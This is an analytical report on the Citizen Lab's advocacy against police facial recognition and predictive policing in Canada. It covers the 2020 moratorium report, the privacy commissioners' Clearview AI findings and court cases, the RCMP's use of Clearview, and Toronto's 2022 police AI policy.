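# The Citizen Lab's policy work on facial recognition and police AI in Canada, 2020 to 2026

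## The 2020 report on algorithmic policing and its call for a moratorium

The Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. Much of its work is on spyware and internet censorship, but it also works on law and policy. Since 2020, its researchers have pressed Canadian governments, regulators and police boards to halt or restrict police use of facial recognition and predictive policing software. Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces to suggest who the person is. Predictive policing software uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The researchers use the term "algorithmic policing" for both, along with other software that automates surveillance, such as licence plate readers and programs that search social media.

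Most large Canadian cities run their own police forces, Ontario and Quebec have provincial forces, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, covers much of the rest of the country. Few people outside these forces knew which algorithmic policing tools they had. In *To Surveil and Predict*, Robertson, Khoo and Song (2020) tried to find out and to work out what the law should allow.

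Kate Robertson, a criminal defence lawyer and former prosecutor, and Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, were both research fellows at the Lab. Yolanda Song, a civil litigator, belonged to the law faculty's International Human Rights Program, which co-published the study. Ronald Deibert, the Lab's director, supervised and reviewed the work. This gave the study institutional backing that later interventions do not always have. Lab researchers often make submissions and testify in their own names, and those statements are best read as their own views.

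### How a face search works

Face unlock on a phone is a one-to-one check that the face belongs to the owner. Police mostly want a one-to-many search, which compares one face with all those in a database and returns the closest candidates.

The software detects a face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photos of the same person. It compares that template with every stored one and gives each pair a similarity score. A preset threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. A high threshold misses more of the people the police are looking for, and a low one returns more people they aren't looking for. The faces that meet the threshold form a candidate list, ranked by score, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right person. The score measures only how alike two faces are, and many different people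 look alike. "I can unlock my sister's phone, and we're not twins," an interviewee from the Black Legal Action Centre, a legal clinic, told the researchers.

When cameras scan a crowd for a few wanted people, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. In a hypothetical crowd of 10,000 people, 10 are on a watch list, the set of people whose faces the system looks for. If the system detects 90% of those 10 and raises a false alert for 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, police get 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. If only one person in the crowd were on the list, about 92% of alerts would be false on average.

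Robertson and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that 91% to 98% of matches were wrong when two British police forces used NeoFace Watch, a product of the Japanese company NEC. These percentages are shares of the alerts, not of all the faces scanned. They also come from live scanning, whereas police in Calgary and Toronto used NEC software to search mug shots, a different task with a different error rate.

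As evidence of racial and gender bias, the report cites tests in which commercial software got darker-skinned women wrong more than a third of the time and white men 0.8% of the time, and it presents these errors as misidentification. But Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran those tests on software that guesses a person's gender. Their result shows that such software can fail some groups far more often than others, but it doesn't measure how often a police search picks out the wrong woman. A US federal study from December 2019, also cited in the report's notes, is better support because it tested recognition itself and found racial bias in many systems.

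### Forecasts built on police records

Place-based predictive policing uses patterns in past crimes to predict future ones. Vancouver's GeoDASH, the first such system in Canada, uses the type, coordinates, date and time of each reported crime. For every two-hour window, it identifies six areas of the city where a break-in seems most likely, and police send marked cars to patrol them.

Person-based systems score individuals. From 2012, Chicago police kept a list that rated people from 0 to 500 on their chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. The ratings used factors such as criminal history, parole status and police notes on gang membership. The police dropped the list in January 2020, partly because the model was unreliable.

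Both are flawed because police records reflect where police looked as well as where crime happened. If officers stop more people in one neighbourhood, they record more offences there. Software trained on those records then forecasts more crime there, and officers are sent back. Because offences elsewhere stay out of the data, nothing corrects the forecast.

Robertson and colleagues present a good deal of evidence that Canadian records have this problem. A 2019 review in Halifax found that police were six times more likely to street-check Black people than white people. Police learned of only 31% of incidents of victimization across Canada in 2014. A 2017 newspaper investigation found that police dismissed about a fifth of sexual assault reports as baseless. The authors conclude that drawing unbiased and reliable inferences from historic police data is "in all likelihood, impossible".

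That conclusion is harder to defend for Vancouver, where police feed GeoDASH only crimes reported by the public. Such reports already made up about 90% of property-crime data. Excluding crimes that officers see on patrol, such as burglaries, prevents the simplest form of the feedback loop. It doesn't fill the gaps in public reporting, since only about half of break-ins and vehicle thefts are reported to police. Still, "impossible" is much more accurate for street checks and gang databases than for burglaries that residents report.

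### What the researchers found

In November 2018, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 10 municipal police services, 7 provincial ministries and 7 federal bodies. They held eight interviews with nine people, four of them from law enforcement, and drew on a closed symposium of more than 60 people in March 2019. They also reviewed board papers, procurement notices, court decisions and press reports.

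Agencies responded to the requests by asking for high fees, claiming privilege or sending nothing, and several requests were still open when the study came out nearly two years later. Toronto police, for example, had bought a facial recognition system in March 2018 for $451,718. The researchers' request covered facial recognition records from that month, but the force gave them no records of the purchase. They learned of it only when it became public in May 2019.

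The table sets out the main findings as of September 2020. It separates tools that police were using from tools they had only bought, tested or considered, because a software licence is weak evidence that police used the software.

| Police force | In use | Bought, tested or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | GeoDASH forecasts of break-ins | |
| Toronto | NEC face searches of mug shots | IBM software able to make forecasts, used only for reporting and statistics |
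| Calgary | NEC face searches of mug shots; Palantir software to link records; IBM software to map social networks | Palantir's predictive functions, not in use |
| Saskatoon | | A model to flag young people at risk of going missing, in development |
| Ottawa | | Three-month trial of NEC face searches, ended March 2019 |
| Edmonton | | Face searches of mug shots, planned for 2020 |
| York and Peel | | The same face, palm and fingerprint system, planned; York budgeted $1.68 million |
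| RCMP | Social media monitoring | A more powerful monitoring system, put out to tender in April 2020 |

Officers in several forces had also used software from Clearview AI, which built its face database from photos on the internet. Police in seven provinces used licence plate readers.

One finding has weaker support than the rest. The authors heard in informal consultations that the Ontario Provincial Police and Waterloo's regional force were using a tool to copy conversations from online chat rooms, some of them password-protected, without a warrant. No document released to the researchers confirmed this. The authors argue that the practice may be unlawful interception. A prosecutor in one case reportedly conceded that it was interception, but not that it needed a warrant, and the Crown dropped the case before any judge ruled.

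Robertson and colleagues did not find widespread use of algorithmic policing in Canada. In a companion guide, Citizen Lab's *Algorithmic Policing in Canada Explained* (2020), the research team wrote that police had been cautious about prediction but had adopted surveillance tools, above all facial recognition, with too little regard for rights. The table shows this difference in adoption. Only Vancouver was running crime forecasts, while seven of the eight other forces had a face search in use, on trial or on order, if the RCMP's dealings with Clearview AI count.

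### The legal argument

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, binds governments and the police. Section 1 lets a government restrict Charter rights if it can justify the restriction in a free and democratic society. Courts can exclude evidence that police obtained by breaching the Charter, but only if the breach comes to light. In 2020 Canadian courts had barely considered facial recognition searches or crime forecasting, so *To Surveil and Predict* bases its arguments on older cases about other technologies.

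*To Surveil and Predict* gives the most weight to privacy. Section 8 of the Charter protects against unreasonable search and seizure, and the Supreme Court of Canada has held that people do not give up all privacy by going out in public. In *R v Spencer* (2014), the Court required police to get a warrant before identifying the subscriber behind an internet address, partly because privacy includes anonymity. Police also need a judge's approval to put a tracking device on a car. The report concludes that facial images deserve comparable protection because a face search can identify a stranger and, with enough cameras, track that person's movements.

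The analogy is weakest for mug shots. In *Spencer*, an internet company held the information that police wanted, but police already hold mug shots, under a federal law that allows officers to photograph people accused of more serious offences, by force if necessary. Robertson and colleagues reply that the files also contain people who were acquitted, had their charges withdrawn or were never charged. Unauthorized retention of such images is unconstitutional, yet each force sets its own deletion rules, and a person may have to apply or even pay to have a photo destroyed. That is a strong argument for removing those images from the databases, but a weaker one for requiring a warrant to search photos that police lawfully keep.

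Section 2 of the Charter protects expression, peaceful assembly and association. People at a protest are usually anonymous to the police, and some may stay home if they expect to be identified. The RCMP has already profiled protesters without advanced algorithms. Using social media among other sources, it identified 313 activists at protests over issues such as resource projects and missing and murdered Indigenous women, then built profiles of 89 of them. Face searches and automated monitoring would make this much easier to repeat.

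On equality, which section 15 of the Charter protects, *To Surveil and Predict* argues that a tool can discriminate without using race as an input if the records it relies on reflect discriminatory policing. The nearest thing to a precedent is *Ewert v Canada* (2018). The Supreme Court found that the federal prison service had failed in its duty to use accurate information because it relied on risk assessments it had long known might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners. That duty came from a corrections statute, not the Charter, so the case supports the demand for reliable tools more than the equality claim.

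The argument about liberty is that police need grounds specific to a person to detain or arrest them, and a statistical forecast about a city block or a type of person cannot provide those grounds. Vancouver police accepted this point for street checks. Ryan Prox, who ran the force's crime analytics unit, said officers learn in training that a forecast does not justify a street check.

Due process requires that defendants be able to challenge a police tool, which they can do only if they know that police used it and can find out how it works. Some machine-learning systems are opaque even to their developers, and vendors may keep the code secret. Prosecutors have also dropped charges, apparently to avoid describing devices that imitate cell towers to collect data from phones. A face search could likewise stay hidden if police treat it as a mere lead and never mention it in court.

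### The moratorium and the case for it

The study ends with twenty recommendations, seven of them urgent. The first is a moratorium, which differs from a permanent ban in that it lasts until stated conditions are met. It has two parts. Governments should stop police from running algorithms over large sets of historic police data until a judicial inquiry has reviewed the practice, and the federal government should convene that inquiry. Governments should also stop the use of any algorithmic policing tool that fails one of three conditions:

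- Reliability: the tool works.
- Necessity: police need it for a legitimate aim.
- Proportionality: its harm to rights does not outweigh its benefit.

*To Surveil and Predict* recommends that police immediately tell the public and privacy commissioners which algorithmic policing technologies they use, are developing or are buying. It says police should get a judge's authorization before using surveillance algorithms at public gatherings or online, and should never rely on an algorithm's prediction to justify interfering with someone's liberty. It also calls on provinces to require an impact assessment and independent scientific testing before a technology is used, and a public report every year. Under its recommendations, governments and police would consult outside experts, including people from the communities most affected, before adopting any of these technologies.

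The summary of these recommendations does not single out facial recognition, but the Citizen Lab guide recommends that police withdraw it immediately and that governments place it under a moratorium. The authors allow for "preemptive bans" elsewhere in the study.

The guide argues that better software would not settle the matter. It says the problem may lie in the technology itself, so that even the most careful use could do serious harm, and that an unbiased tool can still amplify biased policing. The invented crowd shows why this is plausible. If the system were perfect, police would get 10 correct alerts and no false ones, but the cameras would still have measured the faces of 9,990 people whom nobody suspects of anything. Greater accuracy also makes the threat to anonymity worse, because a system that often gets names wrong is a poor way to track people.

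The argument is weaker against a single search for one suspect in a serious crime. Such a search intrudes little on everyone else, and its main danger is the arrest of the wrong person, so accuracy matters a great deal. The three conditions allow for this difference, since they imply that some uses could meet them. A permanent ban on all uses would need a further argument that no use could ever meet them.

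Most of the police side of the debate comes from interviews in 2019, before the study appeared, so police were responding to general concerns and not to the recommendations. Prox called person-based forecasting "too high risk" and said adopting it would be ethically "reprehensible". Vancouver police also kept forecast-based patrols out of the Downtown Eastside, a poor neighbourhood where over-policing was a concern, and watched for other areas that appeared in the forecasts too often. Toronto and Calgary police described face matches as investigative leads, not proof of identity, and neither force sought a judge's approval before a search. A representative of the Saskatoon project said it focused on problems where it could help vulnerable people stay safe.

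These safeguards are real, but they depend on the forces to maintain them. When Vancouver tried to measure whether its forecasts led to more street checks, it had too few checks to tell. Calgary's 2014 draft privacy impact assessment for its Palantir software proposed a dedicated body to oversee data quality and review privacy. In 2019, a member of the city's law enforcement told the researchers that this body was not operating and that a general working group on information management was reviewing system changes instead.

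## The Clearview AI findings against the company and the police, from 2020

The safeguards that Toronto police described to the Citizen Lab's researchers covered searches of the force's own mug shots. In October 2019, some officers began searching for faces with a different product, made by the US company Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of photos the company has copied from the internet. Most of those photos show people who have never been involved in a crime.

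### How Clearview built and searched its database

Clearview explained its system to four Canadian privacy commissioners, who described it in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). A program scrapes public web pages, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, copying any image in which it detects a face, along with the page's title, description and address. A neural network converts each face into a template of 512 values. Clearview keeps the images and templates indefinitely, even if the original photo is no longer online. By early 2021 it had more than three billion images, including many of children.

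An officer who uploads a photo gets a list of similar faces, each with a link to the page it came from. Clearview told the commissioners that it held no names or addresses, but a link could still identify someone by leading directly to their social media profile.

The Toronto police's approved facial recognition system searched about 1.5 million arrest photos, according to the service's internal review, *Clearview AI* (2020). Clearview's database was about 2,000 times larger, which made a search more likely to find the right person but also more likely to find a lookalike. If software wrongly matched one pair of faces in every million, a search would return one or two wrong faces from the arrest photos and about 3,000 from Clearview. A higher match threshold would reduce that number but miss more correct matches.

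### Denials and corrections

In January 2020, a New York Times investigation revealed how Clearview had compiled its database and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it. Toronto police denied using it, then admitted a month later that they had, CBC News reported in *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations*. A police spokesperson said that some members had been "informally testing this new and evolving technology", Global News reported in *Toronto Police Service confirms some members tested Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition* (2020).

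The RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October, but told the federal Privacy Commissioner the following January 29 that it had not used Clearview. The force later explained that the staff who answered had asked its technical experts, none of whom knew that it had. Officers in five RCMP divisions had accounts. The RCMP corrected the statement only after someone stole Clearview's client list in February and the press reported that the force was on it.

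Dozens of Canadian police forces used the software, including nine that had first said they hadn't, according to The Logic's *Dozens of Canadian police forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition*.

### What happened in Toronto

Detectives completed Toronto's review on March 27, 2020, and CBC News obtained it by appealing an access to information request. The review shows in unusual detail how a tool like this spreads.

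Officers first saw Clearview in October 2019 at a meeting on victim identification in the Netherlands, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated it. Detective Constable Amy Davey, of the force's child exploitation section, tried it there on real Toronto cases. By the end of the month the section had a free trial and the intelligence unit was using the software too. Davey gave supervisors the accuracy test, legal verification, testimonials and prices that Clearview had sent. On December 11, Davey presented the tool to about 100 people at an internal conference, and the number of accounts rose sharply.

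By early February 2020, 144 officers had opened Clearview accounts, and 115 of them had run 2,827 searches in about three and a half months. Police had run fewer searches, 2,591, from March 2018 to May 2019 on the approved mug-shot system, which only six FBI-trained staff could use. The heaviest Clearview users came from the sex crimes, homicide and intelligence units, but 22 of the 115 worked in local divisions.

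Sixty-four of the 115 officers said they had searched only for testing or training. The other 51 had used Clearview in 84 investigations into crimes ranging from homicide and child exploitation to fraud and break-ins. The officers said it advanced 25 of those investigations. According to CBC News, investigators identified or located four suspects, 12 victims and two witnesses. Ten of the victims had suffered child sexual abuse.

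Those benefits are serious and explain why detectives were enthusiastic, but they are hard to check. The figures come largely from questionnaires that officers answered after the chief had told them to stop using Clearview, when most of the search results no longer existed. On January 30 the child exploitation section had asked Clearview to delete uploaded photos and results within 24 hours of each search, and the company agreed. Officers had kept screen captures in only two investigations. Deletion protected the people in the photos but removed material that a defendant might need to challenge an identification. Two cases that relied partly on Clearview were already before the courts.

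Detectives met Crown prosecutors on January 30, three months after the trial of the software began. A deputy chief learned of it only on February 4, and Chief Mark Saunders on February 5. Saunders ordered a halt that day. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner first learned of it when police called on February 5, according to the commissioner's *Statement on Toronto Police Service Use of Clearview AI Technology*.

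Nine officers used or opened the software after the order. The review team accepted that none had wilfully disobeyed the order. On March 6, the chief's office banned all artificial intelligence that the force and its civilian board had not already approved.

Toronto police had already carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of a programme's privacy risks, for their system for searching mug shots by face in 2017. But they had to buy that system through a formal tender, whereas officers could sign up for Clearview with a work email address. Colin Stairs, the force's chief information officer, told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that "we didn't have a proper assessment process", according to the House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

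The detectives who wrote the review were less critical, concluding that the force had taken on little risk, although they had no ruling on whether Clearview's collection was legal. They also listed grounds in Ontario's access law for refusing even to confirm that the force had records of a Clearview search. Eric Neubauer, a defence lawyer, told CBC News that the lack of checks could expose cases to Charter challenges.

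### The findings against Clearview

The commissioners for Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated Clearview together and released their findings on February 3, 2021. The federal commissioner applied the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers private companies. The three provinces have their own equivalent laws.

These laws generally require a company to get consent before it collects personal information. The commissioners found that Clearview needed express consent, meaning a clear opt-in, because face templates are sensitive and people who post photos online don't expect them to end up in a police search. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. The commissioners also treated making a template as a separate use of personal information, in addition to copying the photo.

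Clearview replied that it didn't need consent because the photos were "publicly available". PIPEDA has an exception for publicly available information, but its regulations limit the exception to certain sources, including publications, such as magazines, books and newspapers, to which the person provided the information. Clearview argued that any public website was a publication and that a narrower reading would violate freedom of expression.

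The commissioners rejected this argument. Social media pages change constantly, and users can later delete a photo or restrict who sees it, which they cannot do with a printed magazine. Even if a social media page counted as a publication, the federal exception would not cover photos that someone else had posted. That second point is very hard for Clearview to answer because its software could not identify who had supplied each image.

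Even with consent, a company may collect personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioners also found that Clearview's purpose did not meet this standard. They described its business as mass identification and surveillance by a private company. Clearview used photos for something unrelated to the reason people had posted them, often to their detriment, and it put a great many people who would never be involved in a crime at risk of misidentification or a data breach.

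Clearview said that these harms were hypothetical and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. The comparison is weak because a face search can identify someone whose name the searcher doesn't know. Clearview also asked why the commissioners treated it differently from other search engines. The commissioners declined to say what the law required of those companies, which left it unclear how widely their reading of "publicly available" would apply.

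They made three recommendations:

- Stop offering the service in Canada.
- Stop collecting images and templates of people in Canada.
- Delete those it already had.

Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation. It offered to consider staying out for two more years, and to try to limit its collection of images it could identify as Canadian, if the commissioners suspended the investigation and did not publish their findings. The commissioners rejected the offer.

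### Clearview in court

The federal commissioner could not order compliance and would have had to go to the Federal Court. The provincial commissioners could issue binding orders, and did so after Clearview rejected the second and third recommendations. British Columbia's order, from December 2021, banned Clearview from offering its service in the province and required it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' facial data without consent and to delete what it held. Clearview said this was impossible. However, it had agreed to similar steps for Illinois residents in litigation there, and it did not tell the commissioner why it couldn't do the same for British Columbia.

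Clearview lost in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in December 2024 and again in the province's Court of Appeal on February 18, 2026, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. It argued that provincial law could not apply to a company that had stopped doing business there. The three appeal judges held that a company cannot escape an order about its past conduct by leaving. They also held that Clearview still had a real connection to the province because it continued to collect images of residents' faces. An Australian tribunal had put Clearview's database at 30 billion images by 2023.

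On consent and purpose, the judges found the commissioner's view reasonable. They did not decide whether it was the only correct view, which would have been a higher bar. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. The court's docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision on that request as of early June.

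The Alberta case had a more mixed result. On May 8, 2025, the Court of King's Bench refused to quash the commissioner's order, as the law firm Torys reported in *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025). But the judge accepted part of Clearview's free expression argument and found that the limits on "publicly available" information violated the Charter (Ahmad, Cassell and Walker, *Alberta Court Finds Sections of Privacy Law Unconstitutional*, 2025). The judge also upheld the finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, which does not depend on how broad the exception for publicly available information is. The province's Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for October 9, 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021).

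In Quebec, Clearview's challenge had produced no ruling on the merits by April 2026, according to Davidson and Ariganello (2026), in *Scraping The Surface*.

### The finding against the RCMP

The case against the RCMP began with a complaint from member of Parliament Charlie Angus, who feared that police could use Clearview to identify protesters. Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, reported the result to Parliament on June 10, 2021, in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*.

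The RCMP had said publicly that it used Clearview mainly to find and rescue child victims of online sexual abuse. It told investigators it had used the software 78 times: 19 times to identify victims, 14 to look for a suspect on the run and 45 as tests. Clearview's records showed 521 searches from 19 RCMP accounts, only 33 of them from accounts labelled for victim identification. The RCMP answered that one "use" could involve several searches for the same person. Therrien's office accepted that this was possible but not that it explained the searches, and it treated about 85% of them as unexplained.

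A year later, Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage told the House of Commons committee that the RCMP had used Clearview in only three cases, two involving child victims and one involving a fugitive. He said many of the other searches were tests in which officers looked up themselves or celebrities. The 33 investigative uses that the force had reported in 2020 could all belong to those three cases, but Sage did not say so.

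The legal dispute is about section 4 of the Privacy Act, which allows federal bodies to collect only personal information that "relates directly to an operating program or activity". Therrien's office reasoned that a police programme must itself be lawful, so the RCMP could not collect information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully. Otherwise, police could pay a vendor to break privacy law for them.

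The RCMP disagreed, saying that section 4 imposes no express duty to check a vendor's legal compliance, that it lacked the expertise to do so and that nothing about Clearview appeared unlawful. It has a point about the wording, since Therrien asked Parliament to amend the Act to make the duty clear, which would be unnecessary if the text already did so. Its argument about expertise is much weaker. Federal policy required the RCMP to notify the Privacy Commissioner of new programmes that could affect privacy, and it could have asked about Clearview then. Instead it relied on the company's assurance that the images were public.

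The commissioner's reading also depends on the vendor having broken the law, so Clearview's court cases matter to police too. A win for Clearview in a provincial case would not settle what PIPEDA requires, but it would weaken part of the basis for the finding against the RCMP.

Despite the disagreement, the RCMP agreed to train its staff, track new ways of collecting information and assess vendors' compliance with privacy law, all within 12 months. It had already set up a National Technology Onboarding Program in March 2021 to review new tools. In spring 2022, an RCMP director told the committee that the foundations would be ready by the June deadline, but that some training might be late and recruitment was difficult.

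### Guidance for police, and the Citizen Lab's part

Alongside the RCMP findings, Therrien published draft guidance on facial recognition that he had written with the privacy commissioners of every province and territory. Under the draft, police need lawful authority for each use and evidence of a specific, pressing need, not just general usefulness to law enforcement. The commissioners also recommended that officers review matches before acting on them and that forces make sure a vendor had the right to collect the images in its database. They added that some uses could be too harmful for any safeguard to be adequate. They issued the final guidance in May 2022 and called for legislation specific to police use of the technology.

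There is little evidence that the Citizen Lab influenced any of this. In February 2020, its senior researcher Chris Parsons told the Toronto Star that Clearview had allegedly built its system by "illegitimately if not illegally scraping images from the public internet". The Lab reposted the remark in *Toronto police chief halts use of controversial facial recognition tool* (2020). The commissioners reached a similar conclusion a year later, but they opened their investigation after press reports and drew on evidence from Clearview. Other groups had also objected. OpenMedia's *Privacy Commissioners find police use of Clearview AI violated privacy rights* (2021) presents the findings as support for objections the group had raised since 2020.

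The draft guidance shares two of the Lab's three conditions, necessity and proportionality, but both were already well established in Canadian constitutional law, so the overlap is little evidence of the Lab's influence. Robertson and colleagues' main request was that governments halt police use until it met their conditions. The commissioners' draft instead left each force to judge, at least at first, whether its own plans were acceptable.

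## Toronto's police AI policy, 2021 to 2024

Five months before the commissioners published that draft, Kate Robertson and Cynthia Khoo had asked one of them, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, to take a more active role. The commissioner oversees how public bodies in the province handle personal information, and was choosing the office's priorities for the next five years. In a letter dated January 15, 2021, the Citizen Lab's *Consultation on the IPC's Strategic Priorities* (2021), Robertson and Khoo urged the office to make police algorithms a priority.

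They wanted the commissioner to audit and investigate police forces that did not disclose their tools, and to help the province write rules requiring an impact assessment before police use an algorithm. They also asked for a review of how police keep mug shots, fingerprints and DNA.

Robertson and Khoo argued that without audits, exposing a secret tool falls to the people police have charged, and most criminal cases end without a trial. Their example was the chat-room software described in the 2020 report. Waterloo's regional police had since confirmed to reporters that they had used it for about ten years and planned to continue, but Robertson and Khoo still knew of no court ruling on whether it was legal.

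The office adopted "Next Generation Law Enforcement" as a priority, as commissioner Patricia Kosseim noted in *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation* (2021). But its consultation paper had already proposed that priority and acknowledged the concerns in the 2020 report, so the report probably mattered more than the letter.

### A draft with five levels of risk

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that sets policy for the city's police, gave the researchers a more direct opening. It began work on an AI policy in response to Clearview, Colin Stairs told members of Parliament in testimony posted on openparliament.ca. The draft, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, went out for public comment in November 2021. It covered software that uses information about the public to help officers make decisions, or to make decisions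 for them, and sorted new tools into five levels of risk:

- Extreme: police may not adopt the tool.
- High and Moderate: the chief must assess the tool and get the board's approval before police buy or use it.
- Low: the chief must tell the board about the tool and explain the rating.
- Minimal: the chief does not have to report it.

Facial recognition was High. The Extreme level included tools that act without a human check and tools built on illegally sourced data.

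The draft defined the risk levels mostly by example, which left room for disagreement. It rated software that suggests where to send resources as Moderate. But the Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, listed as an example of High risk software that sends units where they will suppress the most crime.

### The 33 recommendations

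On December 15, 2021, three Citizen Lab researchers (Robertson, Khoo and Christopher Parsons) responded to the draft with law professors and staff of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a charity that works for gender equality through the courts. Their letter, *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson, 2021), made 33 recommendations. LEAF and the Lab both supported the letter, though the Lab's researchers signed as individuals.

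The first three would have changed the basis of the policy by requiring every AI system to meet the 2020 report's conditions of reliability, necessity and proportionality. The board would have had to ban or severely limit any system that failed, and withdraw a tool already in use if it later fell short. A risk scale mainly sets how much scrutiny a tool gets, but these conditions first require police to show that they need it, so even a tool with modest risks could fail. The letter also repeated the call for an immediate moratorium on tools that did not meet the conditions, starting with facial recognition.

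Other recommendations would have made the prohibitions firmer or wider. The draft said officers "may not" use unapproved tools, and Thomasen and colleagues proposed "shall not" in their letter. Its ban on mass surveillance covered only "indiscriminate covert monitoring", so police could arguably have scanned a whole population openly, or secretly monitored one community. Thomasen and colleagues wanted the ban to cover both, and wanted the policy to treat mass collection and mass analysis of data as extreme risks in their own right.

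They also wanted independent experts to test a tool and publish the results before police used it. Otherwise, they warned, police could rate a product's risk from the vendor's marketing. They said the board should ban any system whose vendor would not disclose the code or training data needed to explain it. Applied strictly, that ban could have excluded many commercial face-search products even without a moratorium.

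They warned, as the 2020 report had, that accuracy was not enough. They asked for an Extreme rating for tools that use old police records to direct patrols, however accurate the forecasts. They also questioned the board's Low rating for software that transcribes body-camera audio, because it can misquote people who speak in a vernacular and so distort the evidence about them.

Many of the other recommendations concerned oversight after police adopted a tool. The draft required a review every five years. The letter recommended annual reviews, along with error logs, independent audits and monitoring for as long as police used the tool. The last recommendation was to apply the policy to everything police already had in place, including facial recognition, IBM's analytics software and the force's work with Environics Analytics, a data broker.

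### What the board changed

The Toronto Police Services Board approved its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), on February 28, 2022, and amended it on January 11, 2024. The table compares the draft and the requests with the amended text, which does not mark the changes made in 2024.

| Issue | Draft | Request | Amended policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Bans indiscriminate covert monitoring of a population | Ban all mass monitoring, and mass collection and analysis of data | Bans monitoring a population or a significant part of it, and analysing indiscriminately collected data about it | Partly met: no separate ban on collection |
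| Prediction of offending | No specific rule; tools that suggest where to send resources are Moderate | Ban tools that use historic police data to direct patrols | Bans predicting who will offend, and any use of street-check data; tools that suggest where to send police are High | Partly met |
| Illegally sourced data | Bans tools if police know or think the data is illegal, or if its source is unknown | Also ban tools whose vendors withhold the code or training data needed to explain them | Keeps the draft's ban; the chief must report the source of training data and the vendor's record | Ban already in the draft; extra request partly met |
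| No independent validation | No rule | Require validation before use; treat its absence as High or Extreme | Raises a Moderate tool to High if it lacks validation | Partly met |
| Facial recognition | High | Moratorium until it meets the three conditions | High | Refused |
| Existing tools | Stop Extreme tools; report High and Moderate ones | Apply the policy to every tool police have or can access | Assess every tool in use; stop Extreme ones at once; pause High and Moderate ones within three months and seek approval | Largely met |

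Lorinc reported in *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, published weeks after the vote, that the policy had from the start banned predicting who will offend. In some ways the ban goes further than the submission, which concentrated on old police data and patrols. Robertson told Lorinc that the policy seemed to rule out the predictive products once popular in cities such as Los Angeles. That reading is generous for software that forecasts where crime will happen, because the ban covers predictions of who will commit it. Toronto's board could approve a map of likely break-ins like Vancouver's as High risk.

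The policy only partly includes the three conditions. It defines reliability as consistent and repeatable output, so a face search that makes the same mistake every time would satisfy it. Its "justifiability" principle requires that the benefit to law enforcement outweigh the risks, which is close to proportionality. Necessity is not a separate test, although the chief must tell the board what operational need a tool would address. Robertson's main criticism in the article was that police still did not have to seek independent verification that a tool met the conditions.

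On oversight, the board compromised. Police must review High-risk tools every two years and Moderate ones every five. The board kept "may not".

The submission's strongest claim to credit is on independent validation. LEAF and the Citizen Lab identified the missing rule in their letter, and the board added a limited version of it. Kosseim's 15 recommendations, sent five days later, did not include one. Credit on mass surveillance is shared, because Kosseim also objected that the draft ignored overt surveillance, though only LEAF and the Citizen Lab asked the board to cover targeted monitoring too. Kosseim also asked for an explicit duty to assess tools already in use.

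More than 40 other people and groups responded, including Clearview AI. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) concluded that the draft would not keep new technology from introducing bias into policing. Any of these respondents could have prompted a change, and the board's summary of its revisions does not identify which ones did. The summary lists the 2020 report and the Lab's companion guide among the resources that were "helpful in developing this proposed Policy". This is good evidence that the Lab's work informed the policy, but not that it led to any particular clause.

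Like the researchers, Kosseim got less than she asked for. She had recommended a secure, anonymous way for officers to report violations, but Lorinc found none in the adopted policy. Kosseim later told members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the board had not adopted all her office's recommendations.

### Three face searches under the rules

The policy almost certainly bans detectives from searching scraped web images for a suspect's face with a service like Clearview. The Canadian commissioners found Clearview's collection unlawful, and the ban applies even if police only think the data is illegal. The board's own example of an Extreme tool was facial recognition with illegally sourced data that could result in mass surveillance. That example would count against a vendor who argued that the rule covers "training or transactional data" and that its stored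 photos are neither, since the policy defines transactional data as data "entered into a system". Even if a court found the scraping legal, the separate ban on analysing indiscriminately collected data about a population would probably still apply.

A search of the force's own mug shots is High risk because it links a biometric to personal information and can help police decide whom to arrest, but the board can approve it. The policy does not say whether a mug shot that police took lawfully but kept too long counts as "illegally sourced". The rule on unknown sources also covers training data so, read literally, it would ban a mug-shot search if the vendor would not tell police which faces it had used to train the software.

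Live scanning of a crowd is the hardest case to classify because the policy bans monitoring "a population or a significant component of a population" but defines neither term. A crowd of 10,000 is about 0.3% of Toronto's roughly three million people, so police could say that scanning it is not mass surveillance. But if the population is everyone at the event, the cameras monitor all of it. A permanent network of these cameras across the city would be much easier to classify as Extreme risk. For a single event, the board could plausibly treat the system as High risk and approve it, provided an officer checked each alert before acting.

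Under the draft wording, police could have defended live scanning by announcing it in advance or by saying that a watch list made it targeted, but neither defence is enough under the adopted wording.

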